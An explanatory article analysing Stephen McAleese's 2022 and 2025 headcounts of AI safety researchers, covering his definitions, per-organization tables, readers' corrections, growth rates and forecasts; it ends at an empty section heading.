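# Stephen McAleese's estimates of the number of AI safety researchers

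## What McAleese set out to count, and why

AI safety here means work to lower the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The people who do this work are spread across companies, universities, charities and government bodies, and no official register lists them. Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many there are. In September 2022 he put the number at about 400, with roughly 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. In September 2025 he put it at about 1,100, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Both totals are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. On these figures, technical AI safety doubled in three years and non-technical AI safety grew fivefold, though part of the non-technical growth comes from using broader criteria for what to include.

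McAleese describes himself as a software engineer with an interest in AI and AI safety. He wrote an overview of the field's funding in 2023 and co-wrote long reviews of its technical research in 2024 and 2025. His first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), appeared on 28 September 2022 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites that much of the field uses. The second, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), followed on 27 September 2025. Between the two, the first count's total of 400 circulated independently of the post. By March 2024 a forum user was asking what had happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety" figure, and McAleese answered by projecting his old total forward at his old growth rate, without doing a new count.

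The 2025 post appears to be the latest public count of its kind as of December 2026. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, but they remain unpublished, according to a reply on the newsletter of its co-founder Benjamin Todd.

### Why the number matters

McAleese writes in the 2022 post that he made the estimate because the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is, meaning how few people or resources go to it. This idea is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and it applies to budgets as well as to people. *What is effective altruism?* compares the roughly $8 billion a year that the United States spends on preventing pandemics with the about $280 billion it spends on counterterrorism. Terrorism killed around 500,000 people in fifty years, while Covid-19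 alone killed more than 21 million. If the first dollars spent on a problem tend to go to the best opportunities, an extra billion should do more good in pandemic prevention than in counterterrorism.

The size of a field matters for career choice because it can affect how much one more person contributes. Someone who joins a field of 100 adds 1% to its workforce, while an equally able person who joins a field of 10,000 adds 0.01%. The value of their work depends on how progress changes with the number of people. A common assumption is that every doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of extra progress, because early arrivals take the most promising problems. Under this assumption, progress rises with the logarithm of the number of people, *N*, and one extra person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*. The recruit to the small field therefore adds about a hundred times as much as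 the recruit to the large one.

By that formula, McAleese's totals imply that a person who joined AI safety in 2025 added a little over a third of what the same person would have added in 2022 (400 divided by 1,100). That drop is real but small compared with the difference between a field of hundreds and a field of tens of thousands, so a rough count was good enough for most of his readers. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a newcomer adds less as the field grows. If each researcher contributes a fixed amount regardless of the field's size, a person who joined in 2025 added as much as they would have in 2022.

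Headcounts already appeared in career advice before McAleese published his estimates. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, judged the problem on its scale, neglectedness and solvability. Under neglectedness, Hilton wrote that about 300 people were working directly on the risk and that about $50 million was spent on it in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. The forum user tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, called technical safety research "an extremely neglected career path" and urged most readers early in their careers to try it for a few months. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew that advice, mainly because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so.

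McAleese's figure soon served the same purpose. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post of March 2023, compared his estimate of 300 technical researchers with a guess of at least 100,000 people doing machine-learning research, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The number of machine-learning researchers is at least as uncertain as the number of safety researchers. McAleese had already seen the 100,000 figure in a Twitter thread by Todd and thought it far too high as a count of capabilities researchers, since he would include only people who advance the state of the art.

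### The definitions

The 2022 post first appeared without a section of definitions. McAleese added one the next day, after readers' comments. It fixes these terms:

- **AI safety**, which he treats as a synonym for AI alignment, is work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He leaves out nearer-term problems such as the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems.
- A **researcher** is anyone working on AI safety, whether the job title is research scientist, research engineer or research analyst.
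- **Technical** work covers machine-learning research and engineering as well as conceptual research, such as theoretical work on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows.
- **Non-technical** work covers governance, policy and what he calls meta-level work, his own post included.

The first of these defines a field by its purpose. If two people run nearly identical experiments on making a model robust to unusual inputs, one out of worry about extinction and the other to sell a better product, only the first is doing AI safety in this sense. Staff pages rarely mention motives, so anyone counting from public information has to use the employer's stated aims or the research topic as a proxy.

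*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no definitions section. It lists advocacy alongside policy and governance as non-technical work, so it includes campaigners such as Pause AI, whose job isn't research. One commenter asked McAleese to publish his rules for what counts. Another asked whether he meant only the danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and he answered that the technical organizations on his list also covered misuse by people.

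McAleese's 2022 post counts researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), but it also restricts the count to people who work full-time on AI safety, and the two rules can give different totals. An engineer at an AI company who spends half the week on new alignment methods and the other half testing ordinary products is half a researcher by the definition of an FTE, but counts as zero under the full-time rule. McAleese counted part-time employees of the research group Epoch AI as about half a person each, but in 2025 he told a commenter that a researcher who splits time between safety and other work "would not be counted". Forty such engineers at one company would come to 20 FTEs under the first rule and zero under the second. In 2022, he had entered 20 for the entire technical safety staff of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

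The 2022 definition explicitly excludes AI ethics work such as studying bias in hiring software, but in practice, whether a scholar who does that work is counted depends on where they work. McAleese counted 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI's ethics and place in the humanities as well as its long-term risks. A member of its staff commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6 people, worked on risks from transformative AI, and expected a similar fraction at other broad institutes on the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each non-technical organization and could lower this one.

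Support staff pose a similar but smaller problem. AI Impacts, a small research group, listed two researchers and two support staff on its website in 2022. McAleese's estimate for the group was three.

### The estimates he started from

McAleese wrote that when he began, the generally accepted figure was 100 full-time researchers, to the nearest order of magnitude. The seven earlier estimates he had collected don't all count the same people. An article in Vox, a 2021 presentation and two forum posts from 2022 covered only technical researchers. One of the posts is probably tlevin's, since the range and the year match. Todd, arguing on Twitter that the field wasn't full, multiplied ten safety groups by ten researchers each. He seems to have meant technical researchers too, since he later compared the result with a technical estimate. Hilton counted everyone working directly on the risk. The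 remaining estimate did the same, but only for effective altruists. It was based on how many of the movement's 2,000 or so most engaged members worked on AI safety.

| Estimate | Year | Number | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox article | 2020 | about 50 | technical, full-time |
| Presentation | 2021 | fewer than 100 | technical, full-time |
| Highly engaged effective altruists | 2021 | 450 | technical and non-technical |
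| tlevin | 2022 | 100–200 | technical, full-time |
| LessWrong post | 2022 | about 150 | technical, full-time |
| Todd's thread | 2022 | about 100 | apparently technical |
| Hilton | 2022 | about 300 (90% interval 100–1,500) | technical and non-technical |

The technical rows appear to show the field doubling or tripling in two years, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that. In a footnote, tlevin cites "fewer than 100" for 2017 and "around 50" for 2018, while Todd's thread gives about 30 for 2017. Sources therefore disagree about a single year by as much as the field is supposed to have grown in several, and a figure of 50 could fit either 2018 or 2020.

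Hilton and Todd both gave an estimate of 300, but they were counting different groups. Hilton meant everyone working on AI safety, and thought about two-thirds of them, or about 200, did technical research. Todd, commenting under McAleese's post on 3 October 2022, said that his thread had been off the top of his head and had missed a year of growth. His newer estimate was 300 technical researchers, about 100 more than Hilton's, and he thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

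The estimates may not be independent either. Hilton used AI Watch, an online database of people and organizations in the field, and estimated what share of each organization's listed staff worked directly on existential risk. A commenter on McAleese's post pointed out that the introduction to effective altruism containing Todd's estimate also cited AI Watch, and that the database lacked several well-known researchers and whole organizations, including the Alignment Research Center. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an earlier attempt to estimate the field's size, found 778 names in the database, but many were inactive or concerned with other existential risks. Hilton's very wide interval seems reasonable given these flaws in the data.

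Hilton also counted more strictly than McAleese. When a reader asked how only 300 people could still be working on the problem after a decade of attention, Hilton replied that he counted only direct work, which excluded people still training and the time he had spent writing the profile. McAleese counted meta-level writing as non-technical research, and his technical total could include graduate students and members of training programmes. These different rules alone might explain the difference of 100 between their totals.

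McAleese's technical estimate was higher than every technical figure in the table. He said this could be because the field had grown since the older estimates or because he had included more organizations. It isn't possible to tell from the earlier numbers how much each contributed. Adding up his estimates for each organization gave a total of 363 for both kinds of work, which he rounded to 400, with a range from 140 to 761. He still wrote that, to be conservative, the right order of magnitude was around 100, although 363 is slightly nearer to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale.

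## How the 2022 and 2025 headcounts were made

McAleese calls his method an organizational estimate. In both years, he listed the organizations that work on AI safety, estimated how many people at each one worked on it full-time, and added up the numbers. In 2025 he included many more organizations but estimated each one more roughly. Some of the increase from 400 to 1,100 therefore comes from the longer list.

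### The 2022 count

McAleese used four kinds of source for the 2022 figures. He ranked web pages listing an organization's researchers as the most reliable, followed by information from people who worked there, counts of people who had written publications or forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee counts.

McAleese counted authors at DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places. DeepMind tagged its safety publications, so he could count the distinct names on them. He had to sort OpenAI's publications himself. This method can overcount, because someone who helped with a single safety paper counts as much as someone who works only on safety. It can also undercount, because it misses full-time safety engineers who never publish.

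Each organization got a point estimate, a lower and an upper bound (labelled as a 95% confidence interval), and a grade for how confident he was. The technical table has 22 rows, with the smaller ones combined here:

| Technical, 2022 | Estimate | Bounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 80 | 15–150 | medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 25 | 5–50 | medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | medium |
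| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | high |
| Six organizations with 10 each | 60 | 30–114 | mostly high |
| Ten smaller groups | 45 | 24–74 | mixed |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 | medium |

The largest row, "Other", holds 80 people, or 29% of the technical total. They had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and didn't work at any of the listed organizations. They included independent researchers, master's and PhD students, and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS (now MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. It's debatable whether someone on a programme lasting a few months is a full-time researcher, but the row's bounds of 15 and 150 are wide enough to cover either answer. The rows that McAleese graded "high" add up to only 86 people,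 a little under a third of the total.

The non-technical table is shorter, with 13 rows and a total of 86 people, with bounds of 41 and 203. Five rows have 10 people each: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); OpenAI; DeepMind; and another "Other". For the "Other" row, McAleese looked at the roughly 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar and found about 8 who weren't at an organization he had already listed. He graded his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind "low" and gave each a range of 1 to 20. He considered the technical total more accurate because technical research is easier to define and he had spent more time on it.

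### What the ranges mean

McAleese got the range of 99 to 558 by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which makes it wider than the individual estimates justify. The true number would be 99 only if he had overestimated nearly every organization by about as much as he thought plausible.

If the errors were independent, an overestimate at one organization would often cancel an underestimate at another. The usual way to account for this is to square the distance from each estimate to its bound, add the squares, and take the square root. For McAleese's table, this gives a margin of about 74 below the total and 97 above it, so the range becomes roughly 200 to 375. The same calculation narrows the non-technical range to about 70 to 130.

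Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the "Other" row. Even if the rest were exactly right, the total could still be anywhere from 212 to 347. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on the EA Forum, had told McAleese that a better count of independent researchers was important and feasible.

The errors probably weren't fully independent, though. For example, a decision to count graduate students raises the figures for several university groups at once. The right range is therefore likely somewhat wider than 200 to 375. Neither range allows for organizations McAleese hadn't heard of. He warned that he had probably missed some and that the true figures could be higher.

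### What readers changed

Readers began correcting the tables within hours of publication. The first version had 93 non-technical researchers. A commenter called Mauricio went through it row by row and argued that about 55 was more accurate.

McAleese accepted much of this. He removed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which he had listed with 10 people, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), listed with 5, because neither seemed to have any full-time researchers. He moved the company GoodAI and its 10 people to the technical side, and cut Epoch AI from 10 to 4. These changes and some smaller reductions removed 40 of the original 93 people from the table.

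Other changes added 33. Peter Wildeford pointed out that the think tank Rethink Priorities had eight people working on AI governance. McAleese also added 5 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and 10 for "Other", and doubled his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each. The total ended up at 86, only 7 below where it started, even though he had removed more than two-fifths of the original entries. It changed so little because the errors that readers found happened to roughly cancel out, which doesn't necessarily mean the total was accurate.

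Some disagreements were about how much of an organization's staff to count. Mauricio said CSET wasn't focused on AI safety and that he had it "on good word" that well under 10 of its researchers were. McAleese kept the figure at 10. He had found a core group of about 5 and another 20 to 30 researchers, who had produced more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance.

McAleese conceded more on two Cambridge institutes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed many advisers and affiliates for its AI work but only about three research staff, so he lowered its figure from 5 to 3. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he counted 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. Mauricio thought five of the people on the centre's page were relevant, one of whom was already in the CSER figure and another of whom didn't seem to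 work on safety. McAleese cut the Leverhulme figure from 10 to 5, and then to 4.

The main technical correction came from Thomas Kwa, who noticed that McAleese was counting some people twice. An early version had a row for Alignment Forum authors, but several of the most prominent ones were already counted under their employers, such as the Alignment Research Center and DeepMind. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months, which produced the "Other" row of 80.

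McAleese and a LessWrong reader reached very different estimates for CHAI from the same staff page. The reader judged that about six of the people listed were doing alignment research. McAleese counted 40 names, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and lowered his estimate from 30 to 25.

McAleese kept updating the table after September 2022. In February 2023 he added two university groups that a reader had suggested, with five people between them, so the published total of 277 combines counts from different months.

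### The 2025 count

By 2025 there were too many organizations to find from memory and forum reading, so McAleese searched for them with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data on organizations. Ben Plaut, a researcher at CHAI, asked whether the staff numbers came from the tool too. McAleese replied that he had used it only to find organizations and had estimated the staff numbers himself from their websites.

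For each organization, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, its publications, and the people associated with it. He told a LessWrong reader that the final number was "an intuitive guess" based on this information. For large companies such as Google DeepMind, he relied more on research agendas and publications, and tried to include the teams that worked full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He published no bounds or confidence grades this time, so readers can't tell from the 2025 tables whether a figure was copied from a complete staff list or was a rough guess.

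The LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The EA Forum copy still has 620 and 489. Both pairs round to 600 and 500. The active organizations don't include three groups, with 25 FTEs between them, that McAleese marked as having closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Sam Bowman's group at New York University, and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

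These are the 2025 rows with 20 or more people, next to their 2022 figures:

| Organization | Founded | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 15 | 40 |
| METR (tests what AI systems can do) | 2023 | – | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 20 | 30 |
| Apart Research | 2022 | 4 | 30 |
| Goodfire (interpretability company) | 2024 | – | 29 |
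| MATS | 2021 | in "Other" | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | not listed | 20 |
| **Non-technical** | | | |
| European AI Office | 2024 | – | 50 |
| GovAI | 2018 | 10 | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | – | 25 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 2016 | 4 | 25 |
| CSET | 2019 | 10 | 20 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | 4 | 20 |
| Pause AI | 2023 | – | 20 |

The Apart Research figure is the least secure of these. Apart runs hackathons and fellowships for people who want to get into AI safety. The 2025 post originally listed it twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, McAleese said it was simply a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The LessWrong copy now has a single row of 30, which matches neither of the originals. (The technical total fell by 16 rather than 20, because the old one was already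 4 short of the sum of its rows.)

Even 30 looks high for the staff alone. When Apart appealed for money to avoid closing, its budget for about a year covered 8 full-time staff, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The other 22 may be people on its programmes, though McAleese doesn't explain the number. Counting them would risk another kind of double-counting, because participants tend to move on to other organisations. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* describes past participants who now work at METR and Anthropic, which have their own rows.

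Other rows are too low. McAleese put CHAI at 10, but Plaut estimated 18 technical FTEs there. In the tables, CHAI falls from 25 to 10 in three years, a drop of 60%. With Plaut's figure the drop is 28%, and even that could come from counting graduate students and interns differently. Comparisons between the two years are therefore unreliable for any single organization and somewhat more reliable for large groups of organizations.

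### Where the increase came from

McAleese didn't break down the rise between his two counts, but his tables contain enough information to do it. The table below sorts the 2025 organizations by whether he listed them in 2022 and, if not, whether they existed then. It keeps the technical and non-technical lists separate and uses 489 as the non-technical total, because the printed table on both sites still adds up to that.

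| | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 total | 277 | 86 | 363 |
| "Other" rows dropped | −80 | −10 | −90 |
| Change at organizations listed in 2022 | +26 | +90 | +116 |
| Organizations that existed by 2022 but weren't listed | +143 | +128 | +271 |
| Organizations founded after 2022 | +238 | +195 | +433 |
| 2025 total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

The technical organizations on the 2022 list barely grew as a group, from 197 people to 223. Some closed, and among those that survived, gains at places like DeepMind and FAR, a research non-profit, were mostly offset by lower figures for CHAI, OpenAI and others. Anthropic and Apart account for almost all of the survivors' net gain. If Apart had 8 people rather than 30, the group's 2025 total would be 201, four more than in 2022.

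The combined headcount of the non-technical organizations on the 2022 list grew from 76 to 166. GovAI added 30 people, the Leverhulme Centre 21, and Epoch AI 16. A Leverhulme Centre staff member put the centre's headcount at about 6 rather than 25, which would reduce the overall increase from 90 to 71.

The 271 people at older organizations that McAleese hadn't listed before are the hardest to interpret. On the non-technical side, they include 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, 15 at the AI Now Institute and 18 at The Future Society, all founded between 2014 and 2018. Most of these jobs probably existed in 2022, so adding them makes the count more complete, or its definition broader, without showing that the field grew. But some of the newly listed organizations were just starting in 2022 and must have hired most of their staff since.

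The field's growth on a consistent count depends on how many of the 271 already worked at these organizations in 2022. If all of them did, a 2022 count that included them and left out the "Other" rows, as the 2025 count does, would have come to 544, and the field would have doubled by 2025. If none of them did, the 2022 count would have been 273, and the field would have quadrupled. McAleese's own totals imply a tripling, which is between the two.

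The non-technical field grew between 2.4-fold and 6.4-fold. The lower end seems closer to the truth, since 107 of the 128 people at newly listed organizations were at ones founded in 2021 or earlier. The fivefold growth in McAleese's rounded figures is therefore probably too high. By the same calculation, technical work grew between 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold, a much narrower range, so his figure of a doubling is reasonable.

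Dropping the "Other" rows, by contrast, lowered the 2025 count. Some of the people in them stayed in the field. Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher, has his own row in 2025, as does MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, whom McAleese had named as an example of a PhD student in the 2022 row, later co-founded Apollo Research, which has 19 people in the 2025 table. But independent researchers without their own row, and students in groups that McAleese didn't list, were counted in 2022 and not in 2025.

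The best evidence of real growth is the 433 people at organizations founded after 2022, who account for about 60% of the net rise. Nearly a third of them, 135, work at three government offices: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments had no such offices when McAleese made his first count. But new organizations can hire people who were already in the field, as Apollo's founding shows. The 433 also include five people who do advocacy work at MIRI, which dates from 2000, because McAleese listed that work in a separate row with a founding date of 2024.

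## Growth rates, forecasts and what more researchers would achieve

Two headcounts three years apart give only one growth rate. McAleese wanted to plot a point for every year but had no counts for most of them, so he used backfilling, which means estimating an organization's past staff numbers from its present size and founding date. His published growth rates depend heavily on the backfilling method, and he used a different one in each of the two posts.

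### Filling in the past

For his 2022 curve, McAleese assumed that each organization had grown linearly from zero in its founding year to its current size. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he assumed that each organization had been its current size since it was founded. An organization that was founded ten years ago and has 10 FTEs today would be counted as having 5 FTEs five years ago under the first assumption and 10 under the second.

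The difference matters most for old organizations with large teams. The 2025 table lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so the newer curve counts 30 safety researchers there in 2010, the year the company began. That is more than half of the 50 FTEs it shows for the entire field that year.

McAleese then fitted exponential curves to the yearly totals. In 2022 these gave growth of 14% a year for technical organizations and 28% for technical researchers. In 2025 they gave 24% for organizations and 21% for FTEs. It looks as if organizations were multiplying faster while hiring slowed down, but the fall from 28% to 21% is no evidence of a slowdown. His 2025 table has enough detail to try both assumptions on the same data:

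| Technical FTEs, from the 2025 table | Straight line from zero | Present size throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 50 |
| 2015 | 22 | 56 |
| 2016 | 26 | 108 |
| 2020 | 70 | 154 |
| 2022 | 132 | 386 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Fitted growth per year | about 31% | 21% |

Both columns end at 604, the number McAleese counted. The second starts much higher, so its fitted curve is flatter, and it reproduces his 21% growth rate. With the old assumption, the same organizations and staff numbers give about 31%, slightly more than the 28% he found in 2022.

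Neither column is a reliable history, since McAleese counted 277 people in 2022, while the straight line gives 132 and the constant sizes give 386. The true number and growth rate are probably somewhere in between. His headline counts, which don't depend on backfilling, rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year. If we allow for the organizations missing from the first list, technical work grew between 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold, or 22% to 46% a year.

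The growth rate for organizations depends only on founding dates, so the change in assumption doesn't affect it. However, the 2025 table includes three groups that closed in 2024 and none that closed earlier. If other groups opened and closed before then, the counts for the early years are too low and the growth rate is too high. The two fits also cover different periods, since the first curve for organizations begins in 2000 and the second in 2010.

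McAleese found that a straight line fitted the data for non-technical work well, but he gave the growth rate as approximately 30% a year, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate. The line that best fits his table adds about 33 FTEs a year, which was growth of roughly a third in 2016 but only about 8% in 2025. The 30% does match the compound growth rate from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025. But those first 10 are DeepMind's present governance staff, projected back to its founding, so the 30% figure deserves little weight.

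McAleese had other evidence of growth on this side. The number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" rose from about 45 to over 300 by 2025. Some of that rise may come from existing researchers adopting a newly fashionable label.

### Testing the 2022 forecast

In 2022, McAleese projected from his 28% growth rate that there would be 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. He expected the trend to hold because effective altruist funding had been rising, more people would take advanced AI seriously as it came closer, and researchers would be able to experiment on systems increasingly like the ones they worried about.

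Three years later he checked the curve against his new count. It had forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than the 604 he counted. Applying the same 28% annual growth rate to his headline figure for 2022, 300 people, instead gives about 629, which is slightly too high.

The curve started lower because McAleese had fitted it to a table of founding dates, which he left unchanged when he updated the main tables after readers corrected his headcount. That table lists 237 people in 18 rows. It has 50 people under "Alignment Forum", where the corrected count has 80 under "Other", and it lacks GoodAI and three university groups. Its higher figures for CHAI and MIRI make up for some of the difference. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives the curve a value of about 231 in 2022, which McAleese described as "about 200".

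The post also gives two dates for reaching 1,000 researchers. The curve reaches that number in 2028, but in his conclusion McAleese wrote that the field would grow from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which would take growth of only 16% a year. At 28% a year, a field of 300 would reach 1,000 in 2027, so he can't have arrived at 2030 by restarting the model from the higher number. He was probably rounding to the end of the decade. His date for technical organizations doubling from 20 to 40 also changes, from 2029 in the body of the post to 2030 in the conclusion.

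Based on the 2025 count, the forecast that the field would reach 1,000 people in 2028 looks about right. Starting from 604, it would get there in late 2027 at 26% growth a year, or in mid-2028 at 21%. But some of the apparent growth comes from a longer list of organizations. Of the 604 people, 143 work at organizations that existed by 2022 but that McAleese hadn't listed then. Without them, the total is 461, a little below the forecast curve.

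The forecast for organizations was much less accurate, for the same reason. McAleese counted 67 active technical organizations in 2025, far more than the 40 he had expected by 2029. But 39 of the organizations in the 2025 table date from 2022 or earlier. If he had known about all of them in 2022, his starting count would have been almost as high as his forecast for 2029.

In his March 2024 reply to the forum user Vaipan, McAleese also applied the 28% technical growth rate to his old total for the whole field, which gives about 580 people after a year and a half. He suspected that the true number could be much higher, because safety research in universities had probably grown faster than the new effective altruist organizations. Extended to September 2025, the same calculation gives about 840, well below the 1,100 he later counted. Most of the shortfall is on the non-technical side, where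 his list had also broadened the most.

### Objections to the curve

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, whereas McAleese's curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and attributed the error to his assumption that organizations stay the same size. Assuming straight-line growth instead gives 22, which fits the commenter's recollection better. He noted that this assumption would also be inaccurate for organizations that grow quickly and then level off.

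Another commenter argued that McAleese was presumably still missing many researchers, because he kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. The new curve had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one had fewer than 50. The commenter thought past revisions suggested a present undercount of 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organizations this time and changed the backfilling assumption.

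The second reason accounts for the whole revision of the 2016 estimate. If the organizations in his 2022 table had always been their 2022 size, they would have had 110 people in 2016. The 2025 table gives 108 on the same assumption, so the revision didn't come from finding early researchers he had missed.

The commenter may still be roughly right about the size of the undercount. The 143 people at older organizations that McAleese had missed equal 52% of his technical total for 2022. Some of them joined later, so 52% is closer to an upper limit on the 2022 undercount from those omissions. If he missed a similar share in 2025, the undercount would be near the bottom of the commenter's range.

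One reader thought the 2025 points made the curves look as if they were levelling off rather than growing exponentially. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include organizations that would start later in the year. That's true, but backfilling would flatten the end of the curve even in December. It gives every organization its present size from its first year, so the total can rise only when a new organization appears. If Anthropic doubled its safety team in 2025, the curve would be higher by the same amount in every year since 2021, and it wouldn't show that the growth happened in 2025. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that hiring has slowed.

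One commenter also worried that AI safety was growing more slowly than capabilities work, which the commenter estimated was growing by 30 to 40% a year. The estimate used figures that appear in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, or nearly 80% a year. Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled, and a tripling over four years is 32% a year. The number of machine-learning papers roughly doubled every two years, or about 41% a year.

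These are loose measures of capabilities research. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it's hard to separate the people who advance capabilities from those who sell the product or do other machine-learning research. The safety growth rate is also uncertain, because the commenter used the 21% figure, which constant-size backfilling had lowered. The gap is smaller if safety grew at 26%, and it disappears at the upper end of the plausible range for technical safety. But even if both fields grew at the same rate, safety would remain just as small relative to capabilities.

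### What more researchers would produce

The first version of the 2022 post used Price's Law to consider whether more researchers would produce more useful research. Under this law, half of a field's work comes from a number of people equal to the square root of the field's total size, so 20 people would produce half the work in a field of 400. McAleese concluded that when the number of researchers grows exponentially, their total output grows only linearly.

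David M. Perlman pointed out in the comments that this was a mathematical mistake, since the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. If a field grows by 28% a year, the square root of its size grows by about 13% a year. Another reader, puffymist, recommended Lotka's Law as more accurate, and McAleese rewrote the section around it.

Lotka's Law describes how unevenly researchers publish:

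*Y* = *C* / *X*ⁿ

Here *Y* is the number of researchers who have published *X* articles, *C* is the number who have published one, and *n*, usually about 2, sets how quickly *Y* falls as *X* rises. McAleese found that 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum best, and he set *C* at 80 for a period of six months. The formula then gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. Multiplying the size of each group by the number of posts per person gives 80, 32 and about 19 posts, and adding up all the groups gives the total output.

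When McAleese doubled *C*, the total doubled. He inferred that a field's output rises in proportion to its size, because growth adds prolific and unprolific researchers equally. But he held *n* fixed, and every term in the sum is *C* multiplied by something that depends only on *X* and *n*, so the total had to double. The calculation assumes, rather than tests, that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there.

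A small change in *n* noticeably affects total output. Counting only authors with up to ten posts, his figures give about 183 posts. Doubling *C* raises this to 366. If *n* also rose to 2.6 because the newcomers were less prolific, the total would be about 301, an increase of 64% rather than 100%.

McAleese cautioned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress. Extra researchers help most when a large problem can be split into parts that people can work on separately, though a bigger field should also contain more exceptionally talented people. His starting assumption that each extra person adds less value as a field grows could therefore still be right. The five-hundredth researcher might write as many posts as the fiftieth, but on less promising questions. Lotka's Law wouldn't capture that difference because it describes only the number of articles people write, not their quality.

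McAleese returned to Price's Law in an August 2023 comment, writing that 20 of the field's 400 researchers might well be making half of its contributions. He expected this to apply to quality as well as quantity. His own Lotka figures suggest that quantity is less concentrated. With the same limit of ten posts each, the most prolific ten or so of about 112 authors would write roughly 30% of the posts, rather than half.

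### How many people would be enough

One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the field looked tiny next to climate change, citing an official estimate of 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in the United Kingdom alone in 2023. McAleese replied that almost any answer was possible depending on the comparison chosen, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people while Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation by himself.

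He thought the fairest comparisons were recent technical projects with a specific goal, and offered four, with numbers he had got from ChatGPT with web search:

| Project | Approximate workforce |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers at about 20 major centres |
| ITER fusion experiment | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTEs in total |
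| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

He concluded from these that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. At 26% a year, technical AI safety would grow from 600 people to 3,000 by about 2032.

The examples only weakly support the idea that this would be enough. Three of the four are successful projects, and successes can't show how often a workforce of that size fails. These projects also had unusually clear goals. The genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like, whereas AI safety researchers still disagree about what a solution would consist of.

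Another commenter objected that most green jobs aren't research jobs, which is a fair point against the climate comparison. The commenter who had proposed the comparison accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought that adding too few resources, or adding them too slowly, would be much worse than adding too many. They also thought the field could already be using its existing resources much faster.

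## Whom the counts miss, and what other measures show

McAleese thought a few thousand people might be enough to make progress on AI safety. Several readers thought his estimate of 1,100 was too low, which would mean the field is closer to having enough people. Ben Plaut, the CHAI researcher who had corrected the figure for his own group, made the most detailed case. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he wrote that McAleese had really counted the people who work at AI safety organizations, and that a lot of AI safety work happens elsewhere.

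### Work outside the listed organizations

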